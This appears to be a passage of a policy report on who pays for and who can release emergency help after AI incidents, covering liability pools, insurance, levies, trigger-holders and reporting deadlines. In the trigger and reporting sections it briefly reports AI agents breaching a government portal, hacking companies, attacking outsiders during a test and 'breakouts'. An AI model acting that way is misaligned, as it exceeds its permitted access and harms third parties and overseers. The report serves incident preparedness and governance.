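One attack of this size would use up about 20 months of funding for the federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which received $20 million a year. Keeping forty specialists on retainer, at the $60,000 each assumed earlier, would take another $2.4 million a year, so the fund could cover one such attack roughly every two years.

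The advances make up nearly half the total. If hospitals later repaid $10 million of them, the net cost would fall to $22.8 million, but the federal fund can't accept repayments from hospitals. The total depends more on the number of victims than on any hourly rate. With 1,000 victims in the same proportions, it would be about $137 million, more than the fund received in all five years.

### How US reactor owners share the cost of an accident

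The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the US nuclear industry pay jointly for a serious accident at any one plant. Reactor owners accept all liability to the public for nuclear damage, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they owe.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident, up to about $158 million per reactor. The total available is therefore

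$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5 per cent surcharge on the shared payments can raise this to about $16.3 billion.

Owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident. In the meantime they pay for private insurance, which averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025. The disadvantage is that collecting the full shared amount would take over six years, because owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. They have never had to make these payments. Three Mile Island led to the largest number of claims, and insurers paid about $71 million, well within the private layer.

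Congress decides whether to provide anything above the cap, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from, so calling the government a third layer of insurance can mislead. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the US cap for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters say the system gives victims a reliable source of money, and critics call the cap a subsidy. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the cap does not limit the actual harm.

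### Copying the reactor pool for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI but introduce it in stages as data on losses become available. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and suggests that each could also owe a share of the losses from any catastrophe one of them causes. He thinks Congress could add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors.

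The AI industry has far fewer companies to share the cost. If six developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion. They would have good reason to monitor one another's safety practices, but one might go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake.

A pool would help in case B because the companies could pay before investigators identified the model. But if the criminals had used a foreign model, US developers would be paying for harm done with a competitor's product. CSIS also contrasts a reactor accident, which happens at a known site under one regulator, with a faulty model, which can cause losses at thousands of organisations at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

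The reactor pool is also nearly 500 times larger than the budget for case B. It could be a model for compensating victims of a catastrophe, but a pool that collects money afterwards cannot pay specialists on the first day.

### AI insurance and exclusions in 2026

Insurers are removing AI from standard policies faster than they are building new products. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes forms that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

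By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

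Specialist AI policies exist, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in older policies that neither include nor exclude it. That estimate comes from Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance.

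For the hospitals in case B, having a cyber policy may matter more than these exclusions, because stand-alone cyber policies generally still cover security breaches that involve AI. But the cover is often inadequate. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28 per cent of losses in the average breach at businesses that have it. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance-law scholars cited by CSIS, expect a proper AI insurance market to develop as the cyber market did. The cyber market took about 20 years to develop, so a government planning for the next few years can't rely on an AI insurance market.

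### Taxpayers, developers, insurers and donors

Taxpayers are the quickest source of money because the government doesn't have to establish fault first. They are also a fair source for work that protects everyone, such as testing the stolen model in case A. Free help for developers is harder to justify because it would subsidise poor security at companies that could easily pay. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes one such proposal, which would give AI companies access to federal incident-response services, often at no charge.

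A levy would move the cost to the industry. *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*, an opinion article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, suggests compulsory contributions based on revenue or scale, paid into a fund run by an independent body. If developers with more than $500 million in revenue earned $100 billion between them, a levy of 0.02 per cent would raise $20 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $2 million. That is affordable, but a careless company would pay the same rate as a careful one. The government would still need to bill the developer responsible for an incident afterwards, as it does after an oil spill.

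Exempting small AI firms is sensible but would leave taxpayers with the risk, as Price-Anderson does for small reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts stay out of the shared layer and need no more than $74 million of insurance. The federal government covers damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. An exemption seems acceptable for a start-up that adapts somebody else's model, but not for a small laboratory that trains a dangerous one.

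Small firms already carry risks they can't control. OpenAI's standard business terms limit most of its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a clinic that spent $5,000 could usually recover no more than that. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, objects that such contracts shift liability to firms with little ability to test or fix the model. Victims with no contract have even less leverage. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing for community defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

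Compulsory insurance could reward safer developers with lower premiums. Weil argues that insurers would judge risks honestly because they would lose money if they misjudged them. He accepts that this fails for extreme catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) nevertheless wants the requirement to focus on catastrophic risks, because ordinary policies exclude them and developers tend to underestimate them. He favours a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

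The Institute for Law & AI doubts that insurers can model the main AI risks or persuade developers to reduce them. In cybersecurity, the evidence that insurance reduces losses is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 per cent. But the firms that bought insurance may already have been more careful. Insurers have also reimbursed ransoms, which gives criminals a reason to attack again.

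Philanthropy is too small to pay for a response. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes a grant of $156,770 to CNAS for research on how the US government detects and responds to AI threats. That sum would pay forty specialists for less than eight hours. Donors can do more by paying for exercises and plans that governments neglect.

Whoever pays for a fund may want influence over it. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for large-scale harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A company that wants to limit its liability might prefer a fund that repairs hospitals without investigating whose model caused the damage. A compulsory levy gives companies less leverage than voluntary gifts, which they can withdraw. Developers should not choose the investigators,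 since Weil warns that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that insurers and their customers sometimes bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. In case B, this could leave the next hospital open to the same attack. The government could require any victim that accepts emergency money to share its technical findings within a day, even if an insurer is paying for the investigation.

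## Who should hold the triggers

Money, contracts and reserve staff are useful only once someone with authority releases them. In the hypothetical attack on 200 hospitals and utilities, a duty officer called out forty specialists on the first day. The officer could do that only if allowed to spend money without first getting a cabinet secretary's approval. The federal cyber fund doesn't allow this, because only the Secretary of Homeland Security can open it.

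### Six possible trigger-holders

The table rates six candidates on how they would probably perform in an AI incident.

| Trigger-holder | Speed | Access to facts | Independence | Accountability | Resistance to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or agency head | Hours to weeks | Second-hand | Exposed to politics | Strong | Strong, sometimes too strong |
| Independent technical body | Hours, if someone is on call | Good, if it can demand records | Good, if the law protects it | Moderate | Good |
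| Preset measurement | Immediate once the data arrive | Only what it counts | Strong once set | Weak, as nobody makes the decision | Depends on the threshold |
| Developer | Potentially the fastest | Best for its own models | Poor | Mainly to shareholders | Poor, as it may play down real alarms |
| Outside evaluators | Days, unless already on site | Depends on the developer's permission | Mixed, as developers are often clients | Weak | Good |
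| International organisation | Days to months | Depends on governments | Exposed to pressure from members | Weak | Good |

Developers often know most about an incident, but they may wait to report it until they understand it fully. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Developers should therefore be able to request help, but others should be able to send it even if the developer says nothing.

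A technical body is better placed to judge an early, uncertain warning. Chatham House, a London research institute, suggests giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises because some already have testing agreements with developers. But their independence needs legal protection. According to Reuters, the three officials whom the White House planned to move from the US testing centre, CAISSI, would report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. An institute can also have a conflict of interest. When agents attacked outsiders during a British government test in July 2026, the institute running the agents was also the one that would have advised on an emergency.

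Outside evaluators usually see only what a developer agrees to show them, and a private research group has no mandate to spend public money. But evaluators could report directly to the official who does.

### How WHO declares an emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts, but does not have to follow its advice. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

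The best-known failure was in 2014, when Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time more than 900 people had died. Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected countries and harm their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, found the delay unjustifiable.

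WHO was quicker with COVID-19. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January, 30 days after China's notice. A later independent panel, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also criticised the many governments that did little in February. Their inaction probably did more harm than the week's delay, since a declaration does not itself send money or staff.

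The Stocking panel proposed an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could call for help before declaring a full emergency. In 2024 governments added a higher level instead, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely across countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid, coordinated international action.

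The new level may make governments take the worst outbreaks more seriously, but it would not have helped in 2014, when officials hesitated to declare any emergency at all. Officials can act quickly when the facts are clear, as in May 2026, when WHO declared the Bundibugyo outbreak an emergency two days after a laboratory identified the virus. Responders to an AI incident may wait much longer for comparable confirmation, so they need a first step that does not depend on it.

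### The terrorism certificate nobody has signed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insurers' largest losses. Before it does so, the Treasury Secretary must certify that the event was an act of terrorism. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision, courts cannot review it, and the original law set no deadline for it.

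The Secretary may not certify an act that causes $5 million or less in insured property and casualty losses. Even after certification, the federal government pays only if insurers' losses from certified acts pass a second threshold, now $200 million in a year. Public records show no certification since the law passed. This is only weak evidence of political reluctance, because few attacks on US soil since 2002 have caused insured losses on that scale.

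The bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terrorism the next day, but Treasury never certified it as one. Insured property and casualty losses appear to have stayed below $5 million, in which case the Secretary had no power to certify it. Even certification would not have brought federal money, because the second threshold, for federal payments, was then $100 million.

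The uncertainty still mattered to local businesses. Some had declined terrorism cover, and their ordinary policies could exclude damage from a certified act, so they might have lost their claims if the act was certified. Others had bought terrorism cover that would pay only if it was. In 2015 Congress ordered Treasury to study a timetable for certification decisions and write rules for the process.

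An official finding about an AI attack could affect private contracts in the same way, since some cyber insurance policies exclude attacks by states. An official should therefore be able to release emergency help without naming the attacker or giving the event a legal label. The official should also have to decide by a deadline, so that victims know whether to look for help elsewhere.

### Signals that could release help

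Officials could act on at least five kinds of signal in an AI incident.

| Signal | How someone could game it | How it could miss an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | Describe a serious event as a minor fault | The developer has not noticed, or a criminal is running a downloaded model |
| Confirmed loss of weights | Put off the investigation that would confirm it | The thief keeps the copy private |
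| Count of victims | Attackers stay below the threshold, or victims exaggerate | A theft has no visible victims at first |
| Failed safety claim | Write claims too vague for any event to contradict | Nobody made a claim about that danger |
| Pre-agreed red line | Test the model gently, or stop just short of the line | The danger does not match any of the lines |

The failed safety claim comes from Ortega (2025), *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, which proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. It might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled user with no security expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If such a user did so with the model's help, the claim would be weaker and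 the developer would have an incident to report.

The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovery. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega bases these steps on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

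Unlike a count of victims, this definition can catch a problem before anyone is hurt. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, and many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use, and this now looks essential. The definition is also very sensitive. If six developers each had 50 claims, and events weakened one claim in ten every three months, the agency would receive 120 reports a year (6 × 50 × 0.1 × 4). A duty officer could read that many, but a fund should not pay out automatically on each one.

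Red lines are limits that governments or companies agree on beforehand. Chatham House suggests that crossing one could activate a prepared protocol, such as threat reporting when a model helps to design biological weapons. A Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) states that a model approaching a yellow line would need more protection and oversight, and that crossing a red line could restrict its development or release. A model may cross either line in a laboratory without harming anyone. The useful response is then to send testers and secure the weights rather than pay compensation.

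Combining signals helps, but the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms depends on how they are combined. Suppose two independent signals each detect 70 per cent of real emergencies, and each gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. If either signal is enough to release help, officials catch 91 per cent of emergencies and have about five false alarms a year. If both are required, false alarms fall to about one in eight years, but officials miss 51 per cent of emergencies. Requiring only one signal suits cheap, reversible steps, for which the *C*/*L* rule sets a low threshold. Large payments need more evidence, but requiring both signals would miss too many emergencies, so people should be able to approve a large release based on one convincing signal.

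### Reporting deadlines from one day to 15

A trigger that relies on developers' reports also depends on what the law requires them to report, and when. The deadlines below come mainly from Fischer and Presta and, for the EU's code of practice, from Zhang and colleagues.

| Rule | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents |
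| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same incidents |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice, which is voluntary | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, which is voluntary | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
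| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | Any event that weakens a claim in a national security case |

Fifteen days is too long to wait for a trigger. In the hypothetical attack on 200 organisations, forty specialists would have examined every victim by about day 9. Even 72 hours would use up the period when containment is most likely to work. A deadline that starts at discovery also does not help if the company discovers the incident months later, as Anthropic did.

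The definitions are a bigger problem than the deadlines. California's law counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have its most dangerous model stolen and not have to report it under that provision. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's mandatory threshold. Fischer and Presta found that none of the 2026 breakouts clearly met the three states' shared definition.

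OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether the company had to report it. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said the definition also includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

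GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. These changes would make a developer's report a much better trigger, because officials could prepare before an outsider was harmed.

### The White House process and its stance on liability

The federal government began to set its own expectations in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. They called this "not optional", but *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) found that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

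The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The developers' warnings could be used as a trigger, but only if someone who receives them can send help.

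The administration's position on liability has shifted. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October the task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification. By November its officials were urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer, because the old standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from an anonymous official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

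Under a memo dated 7 December, agencies are to spend the following 12 months encouraging companies to share cyber threat information voluntarily, and are to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report, according to *Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026).

There is a good case for giving companies that report incidents some legal protection. A candid report may show what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours for early reporting. But exempting developers from liability for the damage itself would remove much of their reason to prevent it. A narrower rule would be better. Under the EU code, reporting a serious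 incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. US agencies could adopt that principle and reduce penalties for companies that report within 24 hours, while still charging them for most of the clean-up.

### China's four phases and a line to Beijing

AI incidents can fit into the general structure of China's Emergency Response Law, which has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. The 2025 guide for generative AI services follows the same phases. Zhang and colleagues report that it sorts security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

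Agreeing on severity levels in advance should shorten the argument over whether an emergency exists, which delayed officials in the European exercises. But the Chinese guide mainly advises companies that provide AI services. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases, comparing their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An emergency fund would be used mostly in the last two phases.

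In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help if stolen weights appeared on a Chinese server, or if each government suspected the other of an attack that rogue agents had carried out. Officials could use it to ask questions and request a takedown, but it would not replace a domestic trigger. Either government might also be slow to admit that one of its companies had lost a model. Duty officers on both sides should therefore be allowed to share basic technical facts, such as the address of an attacking server, without waiting for political approval.

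An international organisation is unlikely to hold a useful trigger soon. Chatham House considers consensus-based forums too slow for an emergency response, and thinks teams of experts from allied countries' AI institutes are the most feasible starting point. These teams could advise a national duty officer or lend staff, while each government kept control of its own money.

### A graded design

No single candidate does well on every test, so who can release help should depend on how much is at stake. The sums and times in this design are illustrative.

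| Level | Who decides | Evidence | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty officer, within two hours | One credible signal | $1 million and 20 retained specialists | 3 days |
| 2 | Head of the technical body and manager of the fund, jointly, within 24 hours | Signs that harm is spreading or that a dangerous model is loose | $25 million and a call-up of reservists | 30 days |
| 3 | Minister, who must notify the legislature | Level 2 is not enough | The rest of the fund | 90 days, unless the legislature extends it |

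A victim, a developer or an outside evaluator could ask the duty officer for help, but none could veto a release. At $500 an hour, twenty specialists working twelve-hour days for three days would cost $360,000. That would leave $640,000 for computing, more than METR used in its investigation at OpenAI. Five false alarms a year would cost at most $1.8 million in specialists' time, and less if the officer sent them home after the first day.

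Level 2 requires two key-holders to agree, one who knows the technology and one who answers for the money. Its $25 million limit would cover the $22 million needed for the first investigation, urgent patching, computing and cash advances in the hypothetical attack on 200 organisations. If each key-holder had a 90 per cent chance of being reachable at night, both would be reachable only 81 per cent of the time. If each had a deputy with the same chance, the likelihood of filling both roles would rise to 98 per cent. If the two disagreed, the minister would have 12 hours to decide, and the level 1 team would keep working.

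Automatic expiry means somebody has to justify continuing. It should stop new orders without cancelling work already under way, or a contractor might leave a hospital with half its network restored. Each level should allow one emergency renewal in case the next decision-maker is late.

Auditors should review every release within about 90 days and publish when the alert, the approval and the specialists arrived. They should also examine requests that officials refused, because if they looked only at unnecessary call-outs, duty officers would soon learn that doing nothing was safest for their careers.

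The United States could not run this design through its existing cyber fund, because the Secretary cannot delegate the power to declare an incident. Congress would have to change that rule. Until then, CISA might be able to pay for a small version of level 1 from its ordinary budget.

### Separate powers to spend and to shut down

The duty officer should not be able to order a company to switch off its model. An unnecessary call-out wastes some money and a few days of specialists' time, while an unnecessary shutdown could interrupt hospitals and businesses that use the model. A shutdown order therefore needs stronger evidence, a more senior official and quick access to a court.

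Keeping the powers apart also makes it easier for companies to ask for help. A developer might try to handle an incident alone if it feared that calling the emergency line would lead to a shutdown. Ortega's proposal has this weakness, because the agency that receives incident reports can also coordinate containment and impose new security requirements.

Some incidents will need both powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off users' access, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If Congress passed it, the duty officer could send evidence to whoever held the shutdown power and have specialists working while that person decided. Chatham House wants powers such as temporary restrictions on AI systems to take effect automatically under predefined conditions, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Automatic activation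 seems safer for spending than for shutdowns, at least until governments have tested the conditions on real incidents.

### Mission creep, secrecy, reluctance and capture

A fund with an easy first step could pay for ordinary computer failures, but a low ceiling, a short list of permitted uses and the three-day expiry limit how much it would spend on them. Some of this wider use may even be desirable, because responding to a few ordinary attacks keeps the fund's staff in practice. Michigan apparently never deployed its volunteer cyber corps while deployment required a governor's emergency declaration.

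Secrecy is harder to resolve, because attackers can exploit published thresholds. The White House has kept its framework for overseeing advanced models private. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies that saw a draft have had to rely largely on memory, and that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release. Semafor reported objections from safety advocates and pointed out that governments do not approve medicines by secret methods. A fund could keep its exact thresholds confidential and still publish who holds each key, how much they can spend and what they spent. Where publicity would alert a thief, officials could delay publication for a fixed period but inform an auditor from the start.

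Ministers would still be politically reluctant to declare level 3, because they would have to tell the legislature that something serious had happened. The lower levels reduce the harm from this reluctance by letting work begin without a declaration. The law could also require the minister to answer a request in writing within 48 hours, with level 2 renewing automatically for a week if no answer came.

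Industry could capture the technical key-holder, since many people with the right knowledge have worked for AI developers or hope to. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, critics accused WHO of exaggerating a mild disease to benefit drug companies. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret, which made the accusation harder to answer. A later review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. Key-holders should therefore publish their financial interests, own no shares in AI developers and step aside when a recent employer is involved. The second key should go to someone from outside the industry who doesn't depend on AI developers for future work, such as an experienced emergency manager.
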